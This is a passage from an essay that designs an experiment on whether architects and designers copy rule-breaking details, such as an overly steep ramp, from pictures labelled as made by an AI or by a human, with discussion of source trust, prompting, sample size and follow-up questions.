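Quite possibly, the label would make no difference, as in the experiments with Dutch teachers and unidentified aircraft. Generated images could still do harm, because designers in both groups might copy the steep ramp far more often than those with no picture, and an image generator can supply far more pictures than a colleague can. But finding no difference between the labels would suggest that the problem is fixation, or a readiness to take advice from anyone, and that warning designers about AI in particular would do little good.

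The choice of human source matters too. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people's beliefs about how well humans and AI perform a task affected whether they heeded the advice. Designers may have good reason to trust an architect more than an AI about ramps, but may have no such reason with an illustrator. The experimenter should therefore ask participants how well they expect each source to meet building rules, and perhaps test more than one human label.

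Giving everyone a finished picture also means that designers don't write a prompt or choose among results. To include the prompt, the experimenter could ask designers to write a description, then give them the prepared picture the next day, telling them that an AI or an illustrator had made it from their description. The brief would have to be narrow enough for one picture to fit nearly everyone's description.

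The experiment would need about 370 designers in each group, or 1,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 35% and 45% on a single flaw. The Midjourney experiment had 60. Putting several flaws in each picture would reduce the number of designers needed, but not in proportion to the number of flaws, because a designer who misses one flaw is probably more likely to miss the next.

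Right after the task, the experimenter could ask each designer how steep the ramp was and what the rules allowed, much as Manzey's team questioned students about the space capsule. A designer who can't answer probably never compared the two. If a designer knows that the ramp is 1 in 5 and the limit is 1 in 12, but drew it anyway because the picture was only a concept, the image did not mislead them.
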